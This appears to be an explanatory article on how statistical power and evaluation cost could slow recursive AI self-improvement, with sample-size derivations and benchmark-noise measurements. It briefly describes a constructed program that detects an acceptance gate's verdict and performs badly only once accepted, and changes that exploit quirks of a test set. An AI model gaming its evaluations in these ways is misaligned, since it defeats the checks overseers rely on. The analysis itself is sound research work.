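# Statistical power and evaluation cost as a brake on recursive self-improvement

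## Why a self-improving system has to measure itself

Recursive self-improvement is when an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then helps build the next. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. It stayed a thought experiment for decades, but parts of it are now ordinary engineering. Language models revise their own instructions, rewrite the software that surrounds them and tune the code that trains other models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on such systems and found that nearly all study a bounded form, in which a system improves against a fixed outside measure of quality and people audit the results.

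The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement is a technology that contributes to its own improvement, and the strictest requires full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loosest could fit almost any technology in human history. A middle definition starts from the improvement loop, a repeated cycle in which a person or a program proposes a change to an AI system, tests it, and keeps or drops it. Self-improvement is recursive when the system being changed also produces the changes. Under any of these definitions, something has to determine what counts as better. Chen and colleagues call this the evaluator, and it may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a human judge.

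### The improvement loop

In each turn of the loop, a proposer, usually a language model, produces a candidate change, such as a new prompt, a new tool, a different training setting, or new model weights. The loop applies the change to a copy of the system and runs the copy on tasks whose results it can check. It then keeps or drops the change by applying an acceptance rule to the scores. The next proposal starts from whichever version it kept.

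AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is about as small as such a loop gets. An AI agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps) edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model's prediction error on unseen text went down. The explainer *karpathy/autoresearch* reports about twelve experiments an hour. According to the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, about 700 such experiments produced about 20 changes that carried over, and the time needed to train a model to the quality of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The hit rate, meaning the share of candidate changes that are real improvements, was just under 3 percent. The 20 changes reduced training time by an average of a little over half a percent each.

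Autoresearch improves a model other than the one doing the work, whereas *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code while its underlying language model stays fixed. Each round starts by picking a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers with few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code, and the new agent then takes a coding test. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues on which automated tests judge the fix. Any new agent that still ran and could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored below its parent, and scores affected only the choice of later parents. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a stricter loop for improving the harness,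 meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a model. According to the summary in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an edit must raise the score on at least one of two task sets and lower it on neither.

All these loops rely on tests because proofs are not available. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such a proof for a system built on a neural network, because the effect of a change depends on what the network learned. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

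Tests may also measure the wrong thing. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove an extreme version of this in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They consider a gate, meaning any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects changes, and construct a candidate program that computes the gate's verdict on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. Any gate that always returns an answer must therefore sometimes accept a bad program or reject a real improvement. Guarantees are possible if the gate runs a finite list of candidates for a limited time, but they cover only the score on that limited test. Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the tested score and lowers the true one. They describe this obstacle as structural rather than statistical. Even if a benchmark measured the right thing and contained exactly the right kind of task,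 a statistical obstacle would remain, because a finite number of attempts gives only an estimate of how good a system is.

### Better or lucky

An attempt is one try by an agent at one task, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. An attempt behaves much like a coin toss. Suppose the old version of an agent is a coin that lands heads 50 percent of the time, and the new version is a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The effect size is the true difference between them, ten percentage points. A tester cannot see it directly and has to estimate it from tosses. In 100 tosses the old coin will usually give between 45 and 55 heads, since the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The new coin's results vary about as widely around 60. If a tester tosses each coin 100 times, the better coin will give no more heads than the worse one in about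 9 comparisons out of 100.

An acceptance rule might keep the new coin only if it beats the old one by at least 12 heads. If the two coins were identical, the new one would still pass about 5 percent of the time. This accepted chance of declaring an improvement where there is none is called the significance level. Statistical power is the chance that the test detects a real improvement. For the ten-point improvement, power is only about 40 percent, so the test rejects a large, real gain more often than it accepts it. For a coin that lands heads 52 percent of the time, power is about 9 percent, not much above the 5 percent chance that a worthless change would pass.

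Lowering the threshold to seven heads raises the power to detect the ten-point improvement to about 69 percent, but identical coins then pass about 18 percent of the time. A rule that rejects everything avoids false acceptances but also prevents any improvement. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore treat power as a requirement separate from error control in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a scheme that replaces proof with statistical evidence. Increasing power while also reducing false acceptances requires more tosses or less noise in each comparison.

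Benchmark scores have two sources of noise. One is run-to-run noise, the spread of scores when the same system takes the same test again under the same settings. A given agent is nearly certain to solve some tasks and nearly certain to fail others, but its total varies by chance from run to run. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts it, "One run is one draw." Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) warn in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that a rise from 31 to 33 percent on one run of each system may be only luck, and they note that most researchers run an agent exactly once per task.

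Task-sampling noise comes from which tasks happen to be chosen. Another hundred tasks of the same kind would have included a few more easy ones or a few more hard ones. This noise remains even when a system gives the same answer every time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and neither ever changes an answer. B is still not reliably better, because a fresh set of questions could easily shift either score by five. The total variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of a task-sampling part and a run-to-run part. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The run-to-run part is then two thirds of the total, so repeating the same tasks can remove at most two thirds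 of the variance. Reducing the rest takes new tasks.

Testing both versions on the same tasks and analysing the difference on each one, known as a paired comparison, removes some of the noise without extra testing. Wang compares this to an exam. If one student scores 50 percent on this year's paper and another scores 60 percent on last year's, last year's paper may have been easier, but the same gap on a single paper is stronger evidence that the second student is better. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the measured difference when two models' scores vary equally across tasks with a correlation of 0.5 and there is no run-to-run noise (his worked example gives a cut of a third because of an arithmetic error). In an improvement loop, pairing should reduce the task-sampling part of the variance by more than half, because a candidate change is usually a small edit and the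 same tasks will tend to be hard for both versions.

### Thinking of changes and confirming them

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities rise once AI does most of the work of improving AI. From that point, systems would take months or less to far exceed human ability in a fast takeoff, and years or decades in a slow one. Takeoff speed is distinct from self-sustaining acceleration, the term Cunningham and colleagues use for progress that AI's own contribution keeps speeding up while human labour and compute stay fixed.

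The number of confirmed improvements per week is roughly the number of candidates tested, times the hit rate, times the power of the test. With a hit rate of 3 percent and a power of 40 percent, a hundred tested candidates yield about 1.2 confirmed improvements. Arguments for a fast takeoff often start from the ability to copy an AI researcher thousands of times and run the copies around the clock. These copies can produce more ideas, but if testing capacity is already full, doubling the number of ideas only lengthens the queue. Better ideas do help, because they raise the hit rate or the effect size, and a larger effect is easier to detect.

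The same limit applies to time. If an agent takes one hour to write a change and the test takes nine, writing the change instantly would only shorten the cycle from ten hours to nine. In Autoresearch, each experiment trains for five minutes, so the loop completes about twelve an hour however quickly the agent thinks. Running tests in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost of computing power.

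Cai and colleagues distinguish loops that stall because they generate few good changes from loops that stall because they cannot validate them. In their experiment, validation was a large part of the problem. An agent proposed 288 modifications to its own harness for DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. The preset target was a gain of at least five points from tasks that the old version had failed, with limited change on the tasks that it had solved. On separate audit tasks, with three fresh runs for each agent and task, between 26 and 39 percent of the modifications met this target, depending on how the agent generated them. The validation step used 48 tasks at a time and required a confidence bound, not just the estimate, to clear the target. It passed 2 of the 288 modifications.

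Some of that gap must be luck in the audit, which was itself very uncertain. For the weakest group, the plausible share ran from 3 to 48 percent. The evidence is firmer for one modification, which validation estimated to gain 14.6 points on previously failed tasks. The loop discarded it because the lower confidence bound was 3.8 points and the rule required 5. Further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks, so the loop had rejected a real improvement for lack of evidence.

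### The argument in five steps

The case that testing acts as a brake on recursive self-improvement has four premises and a conclusion. Each is open to challenge.

1. Small effects need many attempts. Halving the effect size roughly quadruples the number of attempts that a test needs for the same power, so a two-point improvement takes about 25 times as many as a ten-point one. But must a loop be sure of each change, or can it keep some duds and still come out ahead over many rounds?

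2. Longer tasks make attempts dearer, slower and scarcer. A benchmark on which an agent always succeeds cannot register any further improvement, so the tests have to get harder as agents improve, and for agents that work through many steps harder often means longer. An attempt that lasts a day costs more computing power than one that lasts five minutes and delivers its result a day later. Long tasks are also laborious to write and to grade, so there are fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues already found the full coding benchmarks too expensive to run on every new agent. Can short tasks, or some cheaper signal, stand in for the long ones?

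3. Improvements shrink as the easy ones run out. Part of this is arithmetic, since a system that scores 95 percent has at most five points left to gain. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the expected number of runs needed to validate a further gain rises at least in proportion to 1/*u*, where *u* is the gap between the present score and a perfect one. The constant in their bound is tiny (with a failure rate of 20 percent and a gap of one point it demands only two runs), so the theorem establishes a direction more than a price. A harder benchmark also restores the room for improvement. It does not restore the supply of ideas, and there the evidence comes from elsewhere: Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress took an ever-growing research effort. Whether AI research follows the same pattern depends on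 something those industries lacked. Does a more capable proposer find large improvements faster than the easy ones run out?

4. Compute and time for testing are limited. Experiment compute, the computing power that a developer spends on trying and testing ideas, competes with training new models and serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the possible bottlenecks, on the condition that AI capabilities and experiment compute are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. How quickly will testing budgets grow, and the cost of an attempt fall?

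5. Therefore the loop slows. Taken together, the premises say that each confirmed improvement costs more than the last while the means of paying for it are finite. The conclusion needs something further, namely that testing binds before the other things that might run short, among them training compute, data and human judgement. A loop can also slow and still be very fast by the standards of human research. Is the slowdown large enough to change takeoff speed?

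## How many attempts it takes to detect an improvement

Testing slows a self-improvement loop only if small improvements take many attempts to confirm. According to a short formula, a tester needs about 390 attempts from each of the two systems being compared to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point gain in pass rate, and about 39,200 from each to detect a one-point gain.

### Deriving the formula

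Suppose two systems each pass about a share *p* of tasks, and each makes *n* attempts on a separate set of tasks. Each measured pass rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The two measurements are independent, so their variances add, and the difference between the measured rates has a variance of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one.

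If the systems are equally good, the measured difference lands more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5 percent of the time. A tester working at a 5 percent significance level therefore declares a difference only beyond that line. Now let the new system be better by a true effect size δ. The measured differences scatter around δ, and 80 percent of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80 percent power that point has to sit on the line, so δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing out the standard error and solving for *n* gives

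*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

where *z*₁ is the 1.96 for significance and *z*₂ the 0.84 for power. At a pass rate of 50 percent this comes to 3.92/δ². A ten-point gain takes about 390 attempts per system, a five-point gain 1,570, a two-point gain 9,800 and a one-point gain 39,200.

The number of attempts depends much less on the error rates than on the effect size. Halving the effect size quadruples the attempts, while raising power from 80 to 90 percent adds a third. Because a loop only has to detect improvements, it could also use the one-sided rule from the coin example, which passes a worthless change 5 percent of the time and requires about a fifth fewer attempts.

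Guarding against false alarms across many comparisons also requires only a fairly modest increase in the number of tasks. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu et al., 2026) compares thirteen AI agents on a benchmark that asks them to rank laboratory experiments by outcome. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. Thirteen agents make 78 pairs, and 78 tests at the 5 percent level would give about four false alarms even if all the agents were equally good. The paper therefore holds the strictest test to a level of 0.05/78, which raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 4.26 and the number of tasks needed by a factor of 2.3. With one attempt per task on at most 100 shared tasks, the smallest reliably detectable difference was between 0.115 and 0.266, depending on the pair. The agents fell into a stronger and a weaker group, and no difference within either group was large enough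 to detect.

One of their comparisons resembles a loop testing a change to a setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.022 higher at medium reasoning effort than at maximum effort, with a 95 percent interval from −0.031 to 0.074. If 0.022 were the true difference, confirming it would take roughly 1,200 tasks according to the formula, and the public benchmark has 100.

The inverse-square rule also appears in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents scored by AUC, a measure of how well a predictive model separates two classes. Detecting the widest gap between pairings of agent and model, 0.0095, takes about 20 runs of each. A gap of 0.0053 takes about 66, close to the 64 that the rule predicts. With only three runs of each pairing, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of possible draws. These gaps were the widest in the data, so their estimates are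 biased upward, and the study recommends planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision.

### Testing both systems on the same tasks

The figure of 390 assumes that the two systems are tested on different tasks. When both are tested on the same tasks, their results correlate, and the variance of a single task's difference drops from 2*p*(1 − *p*) to 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' results. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of tasks needed, to about 196 for the ten-point gain and about 19,600 for the one-point gain. Wang's rule of thumb is that on many benchmarks the paired variance is usually near *p*(1 − *p*), which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

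Only tasks that one system passes and the other fails help show which system is better. For small effects, the formula becomes *n* = 7.85 × *d*/δ², where *d* is the share of tasks on which the two systems disagree and 7.85 is 2.80 squared before rounding. Two systems that each pass 50 percent of tasks disagree on half of all tasks if their results are uncorrelated, and on a quarter if the correlation is 0.5.

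Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, applied this reasoning to language-processing research when the typical test was a fixed set of questions rather than an agent's task. In their worked example, a new system scores two points higher than the old one, and the two agree on 90 percent of questions. Only the new system is right on 6 percent, and only the old one is right on 4 percent. A test with 500 questions has a power of only about 25 percent, while one with 2,000 has a power of nearly 80 percent. The 500 questions would be enough if the gain were four points, or if the systems agreed on 97.5 percent of questions.

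Many published comparisons fell short of this standard. SST-2, a test in the GLUE language-understanding benchmark, had 1,821 examples, enough to reliably detect a gain of about one point, but papers claiming a new record on it reported an average gain of 0.57 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46 percent of the record claims they collected had adequate power.

Weak tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. In the 500-question example, a two-point improvement passes only when luck makes it look larger, so the measured gains that pass average nearly four points. If a loop used equally weak tests and added up the measured gains of its accepted changes, the total would be almost twice its real progress.

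Run-to-run noise limits how much pairing can help. In Miller's example, where the chances of solving a task range evenly from 0 to 1, two runs of the same system disagree on a third of the tasks, and their results correlate at only 0.33. For single attempts to correlate at 0.5, the benchmark's tasks must divide more sharply into those a system nearly always passes and those it nearly always fails.

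### New tasks or more repeats

Miller's sample-size formula keeps the two kinds of noise apart:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (ω² + σ²ᴬ/*K*ᴬ + σ²ᴮ/*K*ᴮ) / δ²

Here *n* is the number of tasks, and systems A and B attempt each one *K*ᴬ and *K*ᴮ times. The task-sampling part, ω², measures how much the true gap between the systems varies from task to task, and it is smaller when the same tasks are hard for both. The σ² terms are the run-to-run part, the variance of a single attempt around the system's chance of success on that task, averaged over tasks. More attempts per task reduce only the contribution of the σ² terms, while more tasks reduce the contribution of both parts.

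Suppose a benchmark has 198 tasks, the chances of success are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two systems' chances correlate at 0.5. Then each σ² is 1/6 and ω² is 1/12. With one attempt per task, the smallest gain the test can detect with 80 percent power is 12.9 percentage points. Ten attempts per task lower this to 6.8 points, and more repeats can't lower it below 5.7. Using the same number of attempts on 1,980 different tasks, one attempt each, lowers it to 4.1 points. Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 points for one and ten attempts per task because the arithmetic error in his pairing example carries over.

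For a fixed number of attempts, trying a new task is therefore never worse than repeating an old one. Repeats make sense when tasks are scarce or when ω² is small, as it should be when a loop compares two versions that differ by a small edit. When Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, the task-sampling error was about a sixth of the run-to-run error.

The tasks also have to be independent. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions at once. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, so DROP is only about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. Likewise, a loop that generates a hundred variants of one coding task gains the equivalent of far fewer than a hundred independent tasks.

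The sum should include ω² if the tester wants to know whether the new system is better on tasks like these, and leave it out if the question is only about these particular tasks. Enough repeats will always settle the narrower question. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where only those questions matter. The sample sizes that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend are also for the narrower question. At a typical run-to-run spread of 1.5 points, they recommend about nine runs of SWE-bench Verified per agent to detect a two-point gain and 36 to detect a one-point gain. With 500 tasks, that is 4,500 and 18,000 attempts, less than half the numbers at the start of this section.

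An improvement loop generally needs the broader answer, because a better coding agent is meant to fix issues outside the 500 in the test set. A change that exploits a quirk of the test set does improve the system on those tasks, so repeating them will confirm the gain without showing whether it carries over to others.

A developer may also want to know whether a method of self-improvement works at all, in which case each run of the whole loop counts as one attempt. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) followed 27 lineages, or separate chains of revisions, in which language models revised their harness, the software around them, for a benchmark of interactive games called ARC-AGI-3. The change in score varied so much between lineages, with a standard deviation of 11.92 points, that the study could reliably detect only an average gain of about 6.4 points or more. Evaluating every saved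 version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to the cost and might have helped very little. If the run-to-run spread of 3.99 points measured for one harness held for all of them, most of the variation would come from the lineages themselves, and even unlimited repeats would lower the detectable gain only to about 5.9 points. That assumption is untested, and if the spread were 8 points, unlimited repeats would lower the detectable gain to about 2.1 points. Without extra repeats, detecting an average gain of three points would take about 124 lineages.

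### Near the top of the scale

Gains have to shrink as a system nears a perfect score. If every improvement removes 5 percent of the remaining failures, the effect size is 0.05 × (1 − *p*), and the unpaired formula gives *n* = 6,280 × *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Pass rate | Gain from removing 5% of failures | Attempts per system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 points | 6,300 |
| 80% | 1 point | 25,100 |
| 90% | 0.5 points | 56,500 |
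| 95% | 0.25 points | 119,300 |
| 98% | 0.1 points | 307,700 |

Detecting the same proportional cut in the error rate takes about twelve times as many attempts at 98 percent accuracy as at 80 percent. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, put the ratio much higher, saying that reliably detecting a rise from 98 to 98.1 percent takes two orders of magnitude more data than detecting a rise from 80 to 81 percent.

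Detecting a gain one tenth as large takes about 12 times as many attempts at a pass rate of 98 percent as detecting the full gain does at 80 percent. The smaller gain alone would multiply the number of attempts by 10², or 100, but the variance *p*(1 − *p*) also falls from 0.16 to 0.0196, which divides that number by about 8.2.

Pairing gives nearly the same answer. Bowman and Dahl cite Card and colleagues, who fitted a regression to the answers of ten strong models to predict how often two systems agree. It predicts disagreement on about 12.5 percent of questions for systems at 80 and 81 percent, and on about 1.6 percent for systems at 98 and 98.1 percent. Because the second improvement is also a tenth the size of the first, detecting it takes about 13 times as many questions. The ratio would reach a hundred only if the systems disagreed as often at 98 percent as at 80, but two systems that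 each fail about 2 percent of questions can disagree on at most about 4 percent.

A twelvefold increase is still large, and the number of attempts needed keeps growing roughly in inverse proportion to the remaining failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows the same pattern in safety testing, where the number of clean results needed to tell a harm rate from half that rate grows in inverse proportion to the rate.

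The remedy is to use harder tasks, but not the hardest. Suppose a change multiplies a system's odds of success (its chance of passing divided by its chance of failing) by the same small factor on any benchmark. The number of attempts needed to detect the change is then proportional to 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the pass rate, and is lowest when *p* is 50 percent. A benchmark that the system passes 2 percent of the time takes as many attempts as one it passes 98 percent of the time, and nearly 13 times as many as one it passes half the time.

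### The cost of a unit of progress

The total number of attempts a loop needs for testing depends on how many changes it has to confirm and how many attempts each test takes. If every accepted change adds the same effect size δ, a given amount of progress takes a number of changes proportional to 1/δ, and each test takes a number of attempts proportional to 1/δ². The total is therefore proportional to 1/δ³. Halving the effect size doubles the number of changes needed and quadruples the attempts needed to confirm each one, so the total increases eightfold.

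With a hit rate of *h* and a power of *w*, the loop runs 1/(*h* × *w*) tests for each improvement it confirms. Counting attempts by both systems, the full formula is

attempts per unit of progress = 4(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*h* × *w* × δ³)

The table applies it to ten points of progress, starting from a pass rate near 50 percent and using unpaired tests. The last column uses 80 percent power and the hit rate of about 3 percent from the autoresearch experiments.

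| Gain per accepted change | Changes needed | Attempts if every candidate were real and every test succeeded | Attempts at a 3% hit rate and 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 785 | 33,000 |
| 5 points | 2 | 6,300 | 262,000 |
| 2 points | 5 | 98,000 | 4.1 million |
| 1 point | 10 | 785,000 | 33 million |

Detecting ten one-point changes takes a thousand times as many attempts as detecting one ten-point change. Pairing at a correlation of 0.5 halves every entry in the table, and reusing stored results for the old version saves about half of the attempts, but neither changes the ratio between the rows.

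Doubling the hit rate halves the amount of testing needed. Raising the effect size by 26 percent does the same, because the formula cubes the effect size and 1.26³ is about 2. A more capable proposer therefore saves more testing by finding somewhat larger improvements than by raising its hit rate by the same proportion. It is hard to say how often real hit rates differ from 3 percent. Card and colleagues examined 143 successive submissions to the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, and found that 19 (13 percent) improved on the previous best by enough for the test to have 80 percent power. Untested ideas presumably do worse, because these were finished systems that somebody thought worth submitting.

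A low hit rate also raises the proportion of worthless changes among those that pass. At a 3 percent hit rate, a hundred tests confirm about 2.4 real improvements. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level also passes 2.5 percent of worthless changes as improvements, which adds about 2.4 false ones. Cutting these false passes tenfold would require about 70 percent more evaluation.

This calculation assumes that the loop tests one change at a time, fixes the number of attempts in advance, and runs every test at the same power. It also assumes that real improvements are all the same size, that their gains add up, and that every attempt costs the same. Later sections consider bundling changes, stopping tests early, and accepting weaker evidence.

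The cubic growth depends most heavily on one further assumption, that the noise stays the same however small the change. This is false for a system with no run-to-run noise, because a small edit alters the outcome of only a few tasks. If an edit repairs one task in a hundred and breaks none, the two versions disagree on 1 percent of tasks. The disagreement formula then gives about 785 tasks to detect the one-point gain, compared with 39,200 attempts per system under the unpaired formula. In this case the number of tasks per test is proportional to 1/δ, and the number needed per unit of progress grows with the square of 1/δ instead of the cube.

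Agents that behave differently from run to run lose this advantage. Two runs of the same unchanged agent disagree on some share of tasks, and that share does not shrink as the edits get smaller. The cube applies once chance causes more disagreement than the edit does, and for one-point improvements, a few percent of tasks flipping by chance is enough.

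## How noisy language-model benchmarks are

The cost of testing small edits to an agent depends on how often two runs of the same agent disagree by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this by repeatedly running unchanged coding agents on SWE-bench Verified.

### The same agents, ten times each

They used three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model with further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, or harnesses. Nano-agent is a minimal one that the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym is a fuller one in which DeepSWE-preview had been trained. Each combination ran at the developer's suggested temperature and again at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, or word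 fragment, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely one. Each of the twelve configurations had ten runs of 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for instance, averaged 23.9 percent, with single runs from 21.4 to 26.4. A developer who happened to get the lowest run for the old version and the highest for the new one would see a five-point gain even if the edit had no effect. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

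Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. The spread grew in four and exceeded 1.5 points in three. The growth may be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, but no pairing showed the near-zero spread expected of a deterministic system. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent also performed worse, solving 20.4 percent of tasks at temperature 0 compared with 31.4 percent at its usual temperature.

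In the same study, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4 percent of tasks in an average run. Over five attempts per task, it solved 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent every time, which leaves 37.4 percent that it solved on some attempts and failed on others. Whatever its chance of solving each task, this implies that two single runs would disagree on 15 to 20 percent of all tasks, on average. The same calculation gives 11 to 14 percent for Devstral-2 in nano-agent.

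For both agents, chance disagreement is well above the few percent at which the cost of testing one-point improvements starts to scale with the cube of 1/δ. If a small edit to DeepSWE-preview gained one point, nearly all the disagreement between the two versions would be due to chance. Confirming the gain would take roughly 12,000 to 16,000 tasks, each attempted once by both versions, but the benchmark has only 500.

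Bjarnason and colleagues instead plan for repeated runs of the same 500 tasks. They calculate how many runs each agent needs for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, given the smallest, median and largest spreads they observed:

| True gain | Spread of 0.7 points | Spread of 1.5 points | Spread of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
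| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a one-point gain at the median spread takes 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts, per system. Testing both versions therefore takes 36,000 attempts, 60 percent as many as the entire study made. At the study's average of about 426,000 tokens per attempt, the comparison would use some 15 billion tokens. A single run of each version is usually enough to detect a ten-point gain.

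Benchmarks with fewer tasks have noisier average scores. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that developers often use to test models, has 30 problems a year. With the same mix of easy, hard and uncertain tasks, a 30-problem test has about four times (√(500/30)) the standard deviation of a 500-task test. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on the larger test would become about 6 points on the smaller one, where each problem is worth 3.3 points.

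### Where the differences start

Each token a language model generates depends on the tokens before it, so one different token changes the probabilities of all that follow. In the runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference between two attempts at the same task came at the fifth token. At temperature 0, it came at the 56th. Attempts still differ at temperature 0 because computers round decimal numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. Across the configurations, attempts typically diverged within the first few percent of their length.

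Even at temperature 0, a trivial difference between two runs can decide the result. In one example, Qwen3-32B tried twice to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. They split at the 94th, where one went on to search for the class and the other to check the source code. The first then searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

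Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify this effect, but they did not test that, since all their runs used one benchmark. The amplification has a limit for pass-or-fail tasks, because an attempt is noisiest when its chance of success is 50 percent. Longer tasks can add noise only by moving near-certain results toward that point. If every task reached it for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the run-to-run variance would rise about threefold. Any further growth in testing costs would have to come from the price of each attempt or from smaller effects to detect.

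### Fifty-two runs of one job

An improvement loop often works on one job with a continuous score, so there is no pass rate to average over hundreds of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* used 584 runs of small loops like this to measure how much their outcomes vary. In each run, an agent received a working program that predicts whether an American flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The agent could edit the program and run up to 40 counted experiments, checking the results on 100,000 labelled flights. The researchers then scored the final program on a million flights that the agent never saw.

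The main experiment ran each of the six pairings of three agents and two models 52 times. The median standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107 AUC, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. The test set was large enough that scoring added only about 0.0005 of noise, and retraining the same program from scratch changed its score by about 0.0002. Nearly all the variation came from what the agents did, so a larger test set would barely have reduced it.

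Telling two agents apart on the same model would take about 39 runs of each on GLM-5.3 and 113 on the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, even at the largest gaps the study observed. Upgrading from the smaller model to the larger raised the score by 0.0091 on average, seven times the standard error with about 150 runs of each model. Comparing one run of each would still have favoured the smaller model 28 percent of the time, and detecting the gain reliably would take about 21 runs of each.

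Large gains were easy to detect, since the average improvement over the starting program was 2.7 times the run-to-run standard deviation. Every run that obeyed the rules beat the starting program, though the weakest did so by only 0.0007. An agent that begins with a mediocre program can therefore find its first improvements with few repeats. It needs tens of runs later, when it has to choose between good versions.

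### Frontier models and training runs

The agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved between 16 and 64 percent of tasks, and newer models may give more consistent results. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI three times each. An agent builds each of 32 web applications and then extends it through nine more requests, while a second model tests the result in a browser. The grade, from 0 to 1, combines the share of tests passed with how long a user would put up with the failures.

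| Model | Mean grade | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

The two best models also varied least between runs. That pattern would help a self-improving system if it held, but three runs are too few to establish it. Two models with the same true spread would show a ratio of measured spreads as large as that between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 about 6 percent of the time, and the table contains 21 pairs, so a ratio that large could arise by chance. After a correction for the small number of runs, detecting a gain of 0.02 would take about 30 runs of each version at Opus 4.8's spread and one at Fable 5's.

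Loops that train models, as autoresearch does, have a further source of noise in the random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data. Running the same script with a different seed produces a different model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych (2018) that compared one score from each of two identical systems. In up to 26 percent of comparisons, the difference was significant at the 5 percent level. The trained models did differ, but the method that produced them was the same. When a loop trains one model with an edit and one without, a difference caused by the seed can be wrongly attributed to the edit at every step. Fixing the seed makes the score repeatable, but the loop then measures the edit's effect for only one arbitrary seed.

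### Errors that more attempts do not remove

Averaging over more attempts reduces noise because random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. It does not reduce bias, which pushes the score in the same direction on every attempt.

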